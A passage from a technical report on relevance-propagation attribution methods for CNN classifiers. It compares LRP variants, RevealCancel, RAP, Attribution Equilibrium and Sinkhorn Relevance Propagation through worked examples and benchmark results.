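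The method assumes that activations are never negative and that a higher activation indicates a more confident detection of some feature. Under the first assumption, a neuron with a negative weight can only inhibit the neuron above it, so Zhang and colleagues exclude it and count only excitation as evidence. Inhibition affects the map only indirectly, by lowering the activations that determine the probabilities. Because pixel values can be negative after preprocessing, they stop the walk at a hidden layer and enlarge the resulting map to image size.

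Probabilities of whole paths can also show which hidden neurons carry the relevance of a region. For each neuron, we multiply the probability that the walk reaches it by the probability that the walk then ends in the region. Gibaru and Nyiri did this for VGG-16 with LRP-z+, on their 200 photographs of cats and dogs. In the median photograph, half of the head's relevance passed through 24 of the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer. The top ten channels for the head and the top ten for the body had only three in common. Gibaru and Nyiri caution that these numbers describe the flow under the chosen rule and are not a causal test of the channels.

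### Giving inhibition a positive share

Gibaru and Nyiri also propose a rule that includes negative contributions but gives them non-negative shares. Each neuron j has its own weight αⱼ between 0 and 1. It sends the fraction αⱼ of its relevance to its positive contributions and the rest to its negative ones:

sᵢⱼ = αⱼ · z⁺ᵢⱼ / Σₖ z⁺ₖⱼ + (1 − αⱼ) · z⁻ᵢⱼ / Σₖ z⁻ₖⱼ

Both fractions are non-negative, so all the bounds hold when the output is positive. Neurons whose contributions all have the same sign use the fallback described earlier. If every αⱼ is 1, the rule is therefore LRP-z+ with that fallback.

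In Gibaru and Nyiri's experiments, αⱼ is the neuron's activation divided by the largest activation in its layer. A highly active neuron therefore sends most of its relevance to the inputs that excited it, while a weakly active one sends more to those that inhibited it. They compare this to Hebb's principle, the idea in neuroscience that connections grow stronger between neurons that are active together. They note that the comparison is loose because the rule doesn't change the network's weights.

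In the first example network, the output is the only neuron in its layer, so its α is 1 and h₁ receives all the relevance. The activations of h₁ and h₂ are 1 and 2, so α is 0.5 for h₁. The relevance of 1 at h₁ splits into 0.5 for x₁, which contributes 3 to h₁, and 0.5 for x₂, which contributes −2.

| Rule | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-z+ | 1 | 0 |
| Node-wise weights | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Absolute-value rule | 0.45 | 0.55 |
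| LRP-0 | 13.5 | −12.5 |

LRP-z+ hides x₂, while node-wise weights show that x₂ matters but not that it contributes negatively to h₁. With node-wise weights, a positive score means that an input influenced the neurons above it, in either direction. The absolute-value rule that Bach and colleagues rejected has the same ambiguity.

### Why the maps for different classes become alike

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) raise the main objection to non-negative shares in *When Explanations Lie*. They argue that rules with such shares produce maps that hardly depend on the class being explained.

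Suppose someone wants one map for "cat" and another for "dog" from the same photograph. The activations are the same in both cases, so the shares below the output layer are too. Only the output neurons split their relevance differently, so the final maps can differ only if this difference persists through every layer below.

Non-negative shares tend to shrink the difference between two classes' relevance. Suppose a network stacks several identical layers, each with two neurons whose shares are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7). "Cat" starts with all its relevance on the first neuron, and "dog" with all its relevance on the second.

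| Layers passed | Relevance for "cat" | Relevance for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.58, 0.42 | 0.42, 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.505, 0.495 | 0.495, 0.505 |

Each layer multiplies the difference by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. In general, if the two neurons send shares p and q to the first input, the factor is p − q. When shares lie between 0 and 1, the factor's absolute value is at most 1, and it equals 1 only if the two neurons have no input in common. With negative shares, it can exceed 1. In the first example network, LRP-0 has p = 3 and q = −0.5, so the difference grows by a factor of 3.5.

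Wider layers behave similarly, because the argument that limits the growth of absolute mass also applies to the difference between two maps. If no share is negative, the sum of the absolute differences can't grow from one layer to the next. This sum shrinks whenever two neurons pass differences of opposite signs to the same input, because these partly cancel.

Sixt and colleagues prove that an infinite product of non-negative matrices converges to a matrix of rank one if the matrices themselves approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. All columns of a rank-one matrix are multiples of a single column, so multiplying it by any relevance vector gives a multiple of that column, and only the scale or overall sign can change. When the matrix entries are non-negative shares of relevance, two columns are orthogonal only if the two neurons have no inputs in common.

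The proof has a geometric interpretation. The columns of the first matrix span a cone. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix mixes these columns, and the mixtures lie inside the cone. Each further matrix narrows the cone until only one direction is left. In simulations, Sixt and colleagues found that the convergence was exponentially fast.

Fully connected layers meet the theorem's conditions. Convolutions with 1×1 filters don't mix different locations, so convergence happens separately at each location. Overlapping 3×3 filters mix neighboring locations, but more slowly than a fully connected layer does. The theorem is about infinitely many layers, so it doesn't determine how similar the maps of a 16-layer network will be.

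### Measuring the convergence

Sixt and colleagues tested a six-layer network, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on 200 images. They compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class, using a similarity measure that equals 1 for identical images. The methods that converge scored very close to 1, and the rest scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

They also started the backward pass from two random sets of relevances and measured the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 if the results point in the same direction. The similarity reached at least 0.99 for every method except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT, a method that compares activations with those for a reference input. Even in the six-layer network, the median similarity for LRP-z+ was above 0.999999.

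DeepLIFT allows positive and negative relevance to influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too. They conclude that negative relevance is crucial for avoiding convergence.

Allowing negative relevance doesn't always prevent convergence. LRP-αβ with α = 2 and β = 1 also converged, although the theorem doesn't cover it. The neurons 3x₁ − 2x₂ and 5x₁ − x₂, with both inputs at 1, show how this can happen. LRP-αβ redistributes a relevance of 1 on either neuron as (2, −1), so the matrix has two identical columns and therefore rank one. LRP-0 distinguishes the neurons, giving (3, −2) for the first and (1.25, −0.25) for the second. Larger values of α and β can prevent convergence in real networks, but Sixt and colleagues found the resulting maps rather noisy.

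They suggest that the problem went unnoticed partly because most pictures in the standard image datasets show one object. They also accept that it may not matter in some applications. In brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease, for instance, local features may be enough to predict the disease, and there is little conflicting evidence to separate.

### Subtracting a second map

Zhang and colleagues had already noticed that excitation maps for different objects can look alike. In their photograph of a zebra and an elephant, the map for "elephant" also highlighted the zebra. To fix this, they added an imaginary "non-elephant" output, whose weights are those of the elephant output with the signs reversed, and subtracted its map from the elephant map.

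In the first example network, the contributions to the output are 4 and −3, so those to the reversed output are −4 and 3. The original walk goes through h₁ to x₁, and the reversed one goes through h₂ to x₂. Subtracting gives (1, −1), which correctly shows that x₂ contributes negatively to the output. Zhang and colleagues then set negative scores to zero, which removes this information. Before that step, the scores sum to zero because both maps sum to 1. Afterward, their sum has no fixed relation to the output, so the method does not conserve relevance.

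Zhang and colleagues tested the subtraction with the Pointing Game, which measures how often the highest point of a class's map lies on an object of that class. They used difficult photographs with small target objects and at least one other kind of object. With the GoogleNet classifier, the subtraction raised accuracy from 60.4% to 72.3% on one dataset and from 37.1% to 48.3% on another. The LRP maps they tested scored 50.2% and 32.7%. When they removed the step that makes each neuron's probabilities sum to 1, accuracy on the first dataset fell to 41.6%. Conserving relevance therefore improved accuracy here, even though the final map doesn't conserve it.

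Subtraction raised the error rate from 38.7% to 57.0% on another task, which was to draw a box around the main object. Zhang and colleagues explain that the contrastive map usually highlights only the most distinctive part of an object.

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) applied the same idea to LRP in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*. According to *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019), their contrastive LRP starts with the target class's output z and gives each of the other N − 1 classes −z/(N − 1). With three classes and a target output of 6, the starting scores are 6, −3 and −3. Negative scores at the input become zero. *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (2023) presents the method as its author's own work and reports that it gave better explanations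 than LRP in qualitative and quantitative tests.

According to the 2019 paper, the penalties can move relevance to the wrong input. Suppose the target class sends relevance of 5.4 to one hidden neuron and 0.6 to another, and the other two classes send a combined −6, all to the first neuron. The totals are then −0.6 and 0.6. If the two neurons have separate inputs, only the second neuron's inputs keep positive scores, although 90% of the target's relevance went through the first.

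Sixt and colleagues reply that subtraction doesn't stop the convergence. The difference between two nearly identical maps is small, and rescaling it for display makes it look substantial. Contrastive excitation backpropagation introduces negative values only in the last layer, so with more fully connected layers below that one, the maps would again become insensitive to class. This doesn't contradict the Pointing Game results, because Zhang and colleagues stopped each network's maps at a layer chosen on held-out images, so the relevance passed through fewer layers than in a pixel map.

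Another approach is to use LRP-0 in the last fully connected layers and LRP-αβ in the convolutional ones. On VGG-16, Sixt and colleagues found that changes in the upper layers mainly made whole areas of the resulting maps stronger or weaker, while the fine detail within each area stayed the same. On ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer, the convergence remained. The bounds also no longer hold for this combination, because LRP-0 has negative shares.

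### What the randomization test can show

Sixt and colleagues also ran the test mentioned earlier that randomizes a network's weights from the output down. Converging methods produced nearly the same maps even after some of the convolutional layers had random weights.

This test has limits. Some similarity is expected because LRP scores depend on the lower layers' activations, which stay the same until those layers' own weights change. Passing the test also proves little, since a method that produced pure noise would pass. Binder and colleagues interpret LRP's low sensitivity to the test as robustness.

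None of this addresses the comparison between the correct class and a random one, which uses the trained network throughout. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) might address it by arguing that these maps show what information in the input the network used, rather than scoring the inputs. If a network uses the same edges and textures for "cat" and "dog", the two maps should look alike. But then a user can't learn from either map why the network chose one class over the other.

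### A comparison on VGG-16

Gibaru and Nyiri compared signed and non-negative rules on VGG-16. They used 200 photographs from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, to measure how much of the pixel relevance was negative, how much of the output went to the biases, and how faithful the maps were. They tested faithfulness with the blurring test described earlier, using patches of 16×16 pixels. They also measured how much of the absolute relevance fell on the animal in 200 photographs of pets.

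To test class dependence, they made two maps for each of 50 more Imagenette photographs, one for the predicted class and one for the second-ranked class. For each photograph, they computed the rank correlation between the absolute values of the two maps. A correlation of 1 means that both maps rank the pixels in the same order by absolute value.

| Rule | Negative relevance | Left to biases | Faithfulness | Relevance on the animal | Correlation between classes |
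|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 50% | 92% | 0.053 | 74% | 0.76 |
| LRP-z+ | 0% | 16% | 0.431 | 82% | 1.00 |
| LRP-αβ (α = 2, β = 1) | 20% | 32% | 0.431 | 86% | 1.00 |
| Node-wise weights | 0% | 10% | 0.419 | 79% | 1.00 |
| Random map | – | – | −0.001 | 58% | – |

A fifth of the pixel relevance that LRP-αβ assigns is negative, yet its relevance is as correlated between classes as that of the two non-negative rules. Allowing negative relevance therefore doesn't restore class dependence on its own, which agrees with Sixt and colleagues' result for the same setting.

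The correlation may overstate the problem because it ignores signs, so a map and its exact opposite would score 1.00. The second-ranked class may also resemble the first and depend on the same object, in which case the two maps should be similar. But LRP-0 scored 0.76 on the same photographs.

LRP-0, the rule whose maps depend most on the class, is also the least faithful rule in the table. It did barely better than a random map in the blurring test, partly because its positive and negative scores largely cancel within patches. Gibaru and Nyiri point out that the test rewards maps that cover the object. In a photograph with one main object, a map can cover the object without distinguishing between classes.

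### Results on ConvNeXt-Tiny

On ConvNeXt-Tiny, node-wise weights had the highest faithfulness of the rules tested, at 0.249. LRP-z+ with the fallback for one-signed neurons scored 0.216, the same as LRP-0. In a second test, Gibaru and Nyiri kept only the 10% most relevant pixels and replaced the rest with a blurred copy of the image. The network predicted the same class as before for 47% of the photographs with node-wise weights and 41% with LRP-z+.

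These results don't show that non-negative shares are better. Activations in ConvNeXt-Tiny can be negative, so dividing them by the layer's largest activation can make αⱼ negative, which makes some shares negative too. A variant that rescales each layer's activations to between 0 and 1 keeps the shares non-negative, and it preserved the class in 53% of the photographs.

In a recent preprint, Gibaru and Nyiri also tested their own rule on 200 photographs per network. On VGG-16, their rule was slightly less faithful than LRP-z+.

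## Tracking positive and negative relevance separately

LRP-z+ keeps scores within bounds by ignoring negative contributions, and node-wise weights do so by hiding the sign of those contributions. Several other methods keep negative scores but handle positive and negative contributions separately, which prevents large opposite contributions from inflating each other or cancelling out unnoticed. These methods differ in what they conserve and in what a negative score means.

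### DeepLIFT and the RevealCancel rule

DeepLIFT's scores add up to the change in the output from a reference input, such as a black image, to the actual input. If the output for the reference is zero, this total is f, as in LRP. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that LRP, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, which averages gradients between the reference and the input, all preserve a total of this kind and differ only in how they distribute it.

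DeepLIFT's simpler rule, Rescale, multiplies all contributions to a neuron by the same ratio, the change in the neuron's output divided by the change in its sum. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use a network that computes the smaller of two positive inputs to show what this ratio can hide:

h = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

f = x₁ − h

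For x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 3, h is 2 and f is 3. With a reference of zero for both inputs, the ratio at h is 1, so the contributions through h are 5 from x₁ and −3 from x₂. The output subtracts these, so x₁ scores 5 − 5 = 0 and x₂ scores 0 − (−3) = 3. LRP-0 gives the same scores. x₁ scores zero even though setting either input to zero lowers the output from 3 to 0.

Their RevealCancel rule gives each neuron separate positive and negative terms. Let p be the sum of the positive changes that reach the neuron and −q the sum of the negative ones. Let z⁰ be its sum for the reference input and g its activation function. The change in the neuron's output splits into

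Δ⁺ = ½[g(z⁰ + p) − g(z⁰)] + ½[g(z⁰ + p − q) − g(z⁰ − q)]

Δ⁻ = ½[g(z⁰ − q) − g(z⁰)] + ½[g(z⁰ + p − q) − g(z⁰ + p)]

The first line averages the effect of adding the positive changes before the negative ones and the effect of adding them after. The second line does the same for the negative changes. These are the Shapley values of a game with two players, the positive changes and the negative changes. Each input then receives a part of Δ⁺ or Δ⁻, depending on the sign of its contribution, in proportion to the size of that contribution.

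In the example, Δ⁺ = ½·5 + ½·2 = 3.5 and Δ⁻ = ½·0 + ½·(2 − 5) = −1.5. The output subtracts both, so x₁ receives 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 and x₂ also receives 1.5.

For a ReLU, Δ⁺ lies between 0 and p, and Δ⁻ between −q and 0, because the slope of a ReLU never exceeds 1. A neuron therefore can't enlarge either part, however closely p and q cancel, but the weights above it can, so the scores are not bounded in terms of f. In the report's first example network, where f = 4h₁ − 1.5h₂ = 1, a reference of zero gives x₁ a score of 8.75 and x₂ a score of −7.75. These are smaller in magnitude than the LRP-0 scores of 13.5 and −12.5, but much larger than the output.

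In this network, the new score for an input is negative when moving that input from its reference value to its actual value lowers the output on average. Adding x₂ lowers the output by 4.5 when x₁ is absent and by 11 when x₁ is present, an average of 7.75. The scores match these average effects exactly because every hidden neuron here has one input of each sign. When a neuron has many inputs, the rule treats all those of one sign as a block, so it only approximates the effects of single inputs.

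RevealCancel can also assign scores through a neuron that stays off. With contributions of 3 and −4 and a reference sum of zero, the neuron outputs zero for both the reference and the actual input, but the rule gives Δ⁺ = 1.5 and Δ⁻ = −1.5. This is useful if the −4 is real counter-evidence that blocked the 3. Shrikumar and colleagues note that Rescale may be better if activity below the threshold is only noise.

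In a 2017 test of RevealCancel, up to a fifth of an image of a handwritten digit was erased to turn it into another digit, starting with the pixels that most favored the original digit over the target. The test measured how far the network's scores moved toward the target, and RevealCancel did better than the other backpropagation methods in the comparison. In a second test, on simulated DNA, the label depended on two short patterns occurring together. Other methods sometimes missed one of the patterns, and RevealCancel helped to recover it.

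### Relative Attributing Propagation ranks neurons by influence

*Relative Attributing Propagation* (RAP) addresses a different problem. A highly active neuron often makes large positive contributions to some neurons and large negative ones to others. In the paper's picture of a dog, separate maps of the positive and negative contributions both highlight the dog. LRP-αβ subtracts one from the other, so most of the relevance cancels, leaving positive and negative pixels scattered side by side. RAP instead treats a large contribution of either sign as evidence of importance.

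It first replaces the contributions to the output with their absolute values and rescales these to the original total. This is the absolute-value rule that Bach and colleagues rejected, applied to one layer.

Each neuron then passes its relevance down in two portions. Let p be the sum of its positive contributions and q the sum of the absolute values of its negative ones. The positive contributors share all of the neuron's relevance R, as in LRP-z+. The negative contributors share an extra amount,

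ν = R · q / (p + q)

This distributes too much relevance, so RAP sums the excess over the whole layer and subtracts it in equal parts from all active neurons in the layer below. Neurons that received little then have negative relevance.

Suppose a neuron with relevance 1 has four active inputs contributing 5.4, 0.3, 0.3 and −4. Then p = 6 and q = 4, so the extra amount is 0.4 and the shift is 0.1 per input.

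| Contribution | Before the shift | RAP | LRP-0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.15 |
| −4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −2 |

The input that most inhibits the neuron gets a positive score, while two inputs that weakly excite it get negative scores. A negative score in RAP therefore means low influence relative to other neurons in the layer, not evidence against the output. Applying the same steps to both layers of the first example network gives x₁ a score of 0.51 and x₂ a score of 0.49, although x₂ lowers the output.

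The shift restores the layer's total as long as every neuron that passes on relevance has at least one positive contribution. At the output layer, the contributions to an output f with bias b sum to f − b. The paper multiplies them by (f + b)/f to account for the bias, which makes their total f − b²/f. This equals f only if the bias is zero. For example, an output of 5 with a bias of 2 gives a total of 4.2.

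RAP also limits how fast the absolute mass can grow. The extra portion adds at most |R| · q/(p + q), and the shift adds at most the same again, so one layer multiplies the mass by at most 1 + 2q/(p + q). This factor is below 2 if the positive contributions outweigh the negative ones and never above 3, but it compounds over many layers. The corresponding factor for LRP-0 has p − q in the denominator and no upper limit. In the table, the absolute mass is 1.2 under RAP and 5 under LRP-0.

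The paper evaluated RAP on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 with images from ImageNet and Pascal VOC. It measured how much relevance fell outside the object compared with inside it, how well the positive area matched the object's outline, and how the prediction changed as pixels were perturbed in order of relevance. It reports that RAP did considerably better than earlier methods on all three. The first two measures favor a method that gives the background negative relevance, but a classifier can use the background. They therefore show that RAP separates objects from their surroundings, but not that its negative pixels are irrelevant to the classifier.

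### Attribution Equilibrium fixes the amounts of both signs

Nam and Lee (2022) questioned conservation itself in *Gradient Hedging for Intensively Exploring Salient Interpretation beyond Neuron Activation*. LRP rules normalize contributions at every neuron, so a larger output only rescales the map, and a negative output only reverses its signs. Nam and Lee instead define evidence as the amount by which positive influence exceeds negative influence, and let the user set that amount. A later version of the method, called Attribution Equilibrium, appeared in a journal in 2024 as *Illuminating Salient Contributions in Neuron Activation with Attribution Equilibrium*.

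The 2022 method first makes a map by multiplying activations in a late layer by averaged gradients, much like Grad-CAM, a popular way to make coarse class maps. Unlike Grad-CAM, it keeps the negative values. Let τ be the sum of the absolute values in this map. The method rescales the positive values to sum to γτ and the negative values to sum to −τ, where γ is a setting between 1 and 2. With γ = 1, the whole map sums to zero.

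For each layer below, it adds up four terms:

- Active neurons receive both parts, in proportion to their activations times the absolute values of their weights.
- Active neurons receive a further τ of positive relevance, this time without regard to how active they are, so that strong edges or watermarks don't dominate.
- Inactive neurons receive −τ.
- Every active neuron loses an equal part of τ, as in RAP's shift.

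The method then rescales the positive and negative parts of the result and repeats the procedure. At the input, it uses deep Taylor decomposition's rule for bounded pixel values.

The four terms sum to (γ − 1)τ + τ − τ − τ = (γ − 2)τ, the total Nam and Lee give for each layer. This total is zero or negative and doesn't depend on the output in the way LRP's total does. Layers with 1×1 filters are an exception, where they set γ to 1 and omit the shift. Their total follows only if τ is the sum of the map's absolute values, though they once write τ as the absolute value of the map's sum.

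The rescaling gives a bound that doesn't depend on depth, because each layer starts from parts of fixed size and growth can't compound. The first term has an absolute mass of at most (γ + 1)τ and the other three at most τ each, so no layer's absolute mass exceeds (γ + 4)τ, or 6τ for the largest γ.

The drawback is that the balance between evidence and counter-evidence becomes a setting that someone has to choose. To illustrate, we can use the hidden relevances of 4 and −3 from the first example as the initial map, which makes τ equal to 7, and apply the four terms once.

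| Setting | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 3.15 | −3.15 | 0 |
| γ = 2 | 7.35 | −0.35 | 7 |

The evidence against the output is as large as the evidence for it when γ = 1, but only 1/21 as large when γ = 2, although the network and the input are the same. The totals differ from (γ − 2)τ because this layer has no inactive neurons to receive the −7. A negative score here can mean that a neuron opposes the target class, that it matters less than others, or that it is inactive.

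Nam and Lee tested their maps with the Pointing Game, leaving out RAP and LRP because those methods give similar maps for different classes. On Pascal VOC 2007, counting all labels, their method scored 87.8% with VGG-16 and 89.7% with ResNet-50, compared with 86.6% and 90.3% for Grad-CAM. Nam and Lee's maps were much more selective, with positive scores on 12.5% of pixels for VGG-16, compared with 69.8% for Grad-CAM.

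In an ablation test with VGG-16 and γ = 2, the first term alone scored 83.9%, and adding the uniform shift raised this to 87.2%. Using all four terms left that score unchanged but raised the score on difficult images from 73.2% to 74.8%. Without the shift, the other three terms scored 83.3%. Most of the improvement therefore came from subtracting a constant in each layer, which lowers weak scores whatever their sign, rather than from a better account of evidence against the class.

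### Relative entropy needs a sign condition

The methods above adjust relevance with hand-made steps. Gibaru and Nyiri instead look for the conserving flow that stays closest to a reference taken from the forward pass. They measure closeness with relative entropy, which needs a repair before it works for signed shares. In the earlier example of a neuron with relevance 1 and reference shares of 2 and −1, the usual formula rates a split into 2/3 and 1/3 below the 0 of the correct split:

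⅔ · log((2/3)/2) + ⅓ · log((1/3)/1) = −log 3 ≈ −1.1

The result is negative because the absolute values of the reference shares, 2 and 1, sum to 3, while those of the wrong split sum to 1.

Rescaling the absolute values to sum to 1 prevents negative results, but both splits then have the same proportions as the reference and score 0. The sign condition distinguishes them by requiring the signs of a neuron's split either to match all the reference signs or to be the opposite of all of them. The split into 2/3 and 1/3 matches one sign and not the other, so Gibaru and Nyiri give it an infinite entropy. The opposite split, (−2, 1), meets the condition but sums to −1, which would suit a neuron with a relevance of −1, so only (2, −1) has both zero entropy and the right total.

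The repair makes LRP-0 the solution of a well-defined minimization problem, but it doesn't make the scores smaller, since the solution reproduces the signed shares exactly, including shares of 200 and −199.

### Sinkhorn Relevance Propagation

Gibaru and Nyiri's new method, Sinkhorn Relevance Propagation (SRP), avoids comparing signed numbers. It splits the reference ρ into a positive part ρ⁺ and a negative part ρ⁻, both written as non-negative amounts on the network's connections. It then looks for two non-negative flows, π⁺ and π⁻, that minimize

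D(π⁺, ρ⁺) + D(π⁻, ρ⁻), where D(π, ρ) = Σ (π · log(π/ρ) − π + ρ)

The sum runs over all connections, and D is never negative. The difference π⁺ − π⁻ must conserve relevance at each hidden neuron and add up to f at the output, so the input scores also sum to f. A negative input score means more relevance returns to the input along negative connections than leaves it along positive ones. Gibaru and Nyiri interpret such a score as counter-evidence.

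The solution has a simple form. Each neuron gets a positive number φ, which is 1 at the inputs. On a connection from u to v,

π⁺ = ρ⁺ · φᵥ/φᵤ and π⁻ = ρ⁻ · φᵤ/φᵥ

The algorithm finds these numbers by going through the neurons and adjusting each φ until conservation holds at that neuron. It repeats this sweep until all the conditions hold at the same time. One sweep takes about as much computation as a pass of LRP.

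LRP splits each neuron's relevance without using the layers below, while SRP balances all layers at once. Suppose one input contributes 1 to each of two hidden neurons, which contribute 4 and 1 to an output of 5. LRP sends 4 through the first neuron. SRP with these contributions as its reference sends only about 3.33, because the input contributes equally to both neurons. With this kind of reference, SRP's result depends on the arbitrary scale of the hidden activations. Multiplying the first neuron's activation by nine and dividing its outgoing weight by nine leaves the network's function unchanged, but SRP then sends about 4.29 through that neuron, while LRP still sends 4.

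Gibaru and Nyiri include counter-evidence by using the LRP-z+ flow as the positive part of the reference and adding the negative contributions at the same scale, multiplied by a weight λ. Setting λ = 0 gives LRP-z+. This reference avoids the problem with units because it uses LRP shares instead of raw contributions.

The first example network shows the effect of λ = 1. LRP-z+ sends 1 from the output to h₁ and on to x₁. At h₁, the contributions are 3 and −2, so the reference for the negative connection from x₂ is 2/3. If x₁ receives a, the counterflow to x₂ is (2/3)/a, and conservation at h₁ requires

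a − (2/3)/a = 1

The positive solution is a ≈ 1.46, so the scores are 1.46 for x₁ and −0.46 for x₂. SRP marks x₂ as counter-evidence without the large scores of LRP-0, but it only accounts for the counter-evidence at h₁. Because h₂ gets no relevance under LRP-z+, the problem excludes its connections, and with them the part of x₂'s effect that lowers the output through h₂.

### The bound on the two flows

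Let R be the absolute mass of the reference, summed over all connections. Gibaru and Nyiri prove that if the positive part of the reference already conserves f, the two flows together have a mass M of at most e · R, where e ≈ 2.718.

The proof compares the solution with an alternative that keeps the positive reference and sets the negative flow to zero. The premise ensures that this alternative meets the constraints. Its objective value is the mass of the negative reference, which is at most R, so the minimum is also at most R. A tangent to the objective function gives a lower bound of M − (e − 1)R for any pair of flows. Combining the two bounds gives M ≤ eR.

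The proof fails without the premise, because the alternative might not be allowed. The raw signed contributions, for instance, generally don't conserve relevance. Their mass is also far larger than f, so a multiple of it would be a very loose bound on the size of the scores.

With the LRP-z+ reference and λ = 1, the bound grows only in proportion to depth. The positive reference carries at most f through each layer. If the bias counts as a contribution, the negative contributions to an active ReLU neuron sum to less in magnitude than the positive ones, so the negative reference adds less than f per layer. For VGG-16, which has 16 layers of weights and 5 pooling layers, R is below (2·16 + 5)f = 37f, and the flows on all connections total less than about 101f. By comparison, the worst-case limit for LRP-αβ with β = 1 was 43 million times f at the input alone.

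Gibaru and Nyiri measured what this costs on their 200 Imagenette photographs with VGG-16, using the same blurring test for faithfulness as before.

| Rule | Median time per image | Faithfulness | Negative relevance | Left to biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-z+ | 0.16 s | 0.431 | 0% | 16% |
| SRP, positive contributions only | 22 s | 0.329 | 0% | 9% |
| SRP, λ = 1 | 93 s | 0.427 | 2% | 40% |

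SRP with λ = 1 took almost 600 times as long as LRP-z+ and was slightly less faithful, with a deficit of 0.004 that was systematic across photographs. Its maps for the two highest-ranked classes had a rank correlation of 1.00, as did those of LRP-z+, so adding counter-evidence didn't make the maps depend more on the class. So far, the argument for signed SRP rests on its bound, because it hasn't been shown to give better explanations.

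### The split depends on where scores may cancel

All these methods require choosing when to add positive and negative relevance together, because only the difference between them remains afterward. The "positive relevance" of an input or a map therefore depends on the level at which the two are separated.

In the first example network, splitting relevance by path gives x₁ two parts, 12 through h₁ and 1.5 through h₂. Splitting by input merges them into 13.5. The total for the input layer is 1, which doesn't show either part or the negative relevance of x₂.

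Here splitting by path adds detail but doesn't change the total positive relevance. It does change the total in the variant with f = 4h₁ − 2h₂ = 2, where x₁ has a score of 2 and the two paths from x₂ cancel. Splitting by path gives 6 units of positive relevance and 4 of negative, while splitting by input gives 2 and 0.

Splitting relevance into individual paths prevents cancellation, but the positive and negative path totals then depend on how the network is written. Suppose we replace h₁ with two identical copies whose output weights add up to the old weight of 4, say 5 and −1. The function and the LRP-0 scores of x₁ and x₂ stay the same for every input, but the positive and negative path totals change.

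| Level of the split | First network: positive, negative | Variant: positive, negative |
|---|---|---|
| Whole input layer | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Single inputs | 13.5, −12.5 | 2, 0 |
| Paths | 13.5, −12.5 | 6, −4 |
| Paths, with h₁ copied | 18.5, −17.5 | 7, −5 |

Each row has the same difference between its positive and negative amounts, so conservation doesn't determine which row to use. With weights of 104 and −100 for the two copies, the path totals would be in the hundreds. A large amount of negative relevance at the path level can therefore come from redundant neurons as well as from real conflict in the evidence.

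Each method adds positive and negative relevance together at some point, where they can cancel. RevealCancel separates signs within a neuron but adds up an input's paths. In the report's second example, where f = 3h₁ − 2h₂ = 1, it gives x₂ a score of 3 through h₁ and −3 through h₂, so its total is zero. Nam and Lee's method separates the signs again in each layer, but only after adding up the relevance each neuron received. SRP keeps a separate flow for each connection, but these flows can cancel where several connections leave the same input.

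## Measuring and comparing maps that contain both signs

People usually read a relevance map to find out how much relevance falls on an object, which patch of an image matters most, or which neurons work together. Answering these questions requires adding up relevances, so positive and negative ones can cancel again after the backward pass.

### The relevance of several neurons together

The normalized relevance measure of Xiong and colleagues defines such sums for any set of neurons. Just as a single neuron's relevance is the sum over all walks (complete paths from an input to the output) through it, the joint relevance of two neurons in different layers is the sum over all walks through both. The framework scales the total to 1, which is already the output of the first example network:

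| | x₁ | x₂ | Both inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 12 | −8 | 4 |
| h₂ | 1.5 | −4.5 | −3 |
| Both hidden neurons | 13.5 | −12.5 | 1 |

This works like a table of joint probabilities, except that some entries are negative and others are above 1. The laws of addition, complement and multiplication described earlier all hold, and only non-negativity fails.

The conditional relevance of x₁ given h₁ is their joint relevance divided by the relevance of h₁, or 12/4 = 3. For x₂ it is −8/4 = −2. These are the LRP-0 shares of h₁, and they sum to 1. Conditioning also works in the other direction, so the conditional relevance of h₁ given x₂ is −8/−12.5 = 0.64. Because x₂ has negative relevance, this positive value means that 64% of its evidence against the output passes through h₁. The sign of a conditional relevance can therefore be interpreted only alongside the sign of the relevance in the denominator.

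One can compute a joint relevance without listing all the walks by running an ordinary backward pass and setting the relevance of all unselected neurons in the chosen layers to zero. To find the relevance that passes through h₁, for example, one keeps its relevance of 4, replaces the −3 of h₂ with 0, and continues to the inputs, which receive 12 and −8. Xiong and colleagues show that several existing methods compute joint relevances. Concept relevance propagation, for instance, maps how much each pixel contributes through a chosen hidden neuron, so its scores are joint relevances of a pixel, that neuron and the output.

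### Adding a neuron can raise joint relevance

When relevance is signed, adding a neuron from a new layer can raise the joint relevance. In the table, h₁ alone has a relevance of 4, but h₁ and x₁ together have 12, and adding x₁ to h₂ raises the relevance from −3 to 1.5. Xiong and colleagues remark instead that adding a neuron lowers the joint relevance, just as a joint probability falls when more events have to occur.

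By the multiplication law, the joint relevance of h₁ and x₁ is the relevance of h₁ times the conditional relevance of x₁, so it can only exceed the relevance of h₁ if the conditional relevance is above 1. The remark therefore depends on the conditional relevance being at most 1, which is guaranteed if all shares are non-negative and the output is positive. Even then, the joint relevance may equal the relevance of h₁ instead of being lower. Under LRP-z+, for example, both are 1.

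Non-negative shares in the lower layers don't guarantee that the remark holds if relevance of both signs arrives from above. Suppose a channel consists of two neurons with relevances of 5 and −4, and each passes all its relevance to a different neuron below. The channel's relevance is 1, but its joint relevance with the first lower neuron is 5. The remark therefore isn't guaranteed to hold in the VGG-16 experiments of Xiong and colleagues either, because they use LRP-z+ in the convolutional layers but LRP-ε in the fully connected layers above them.

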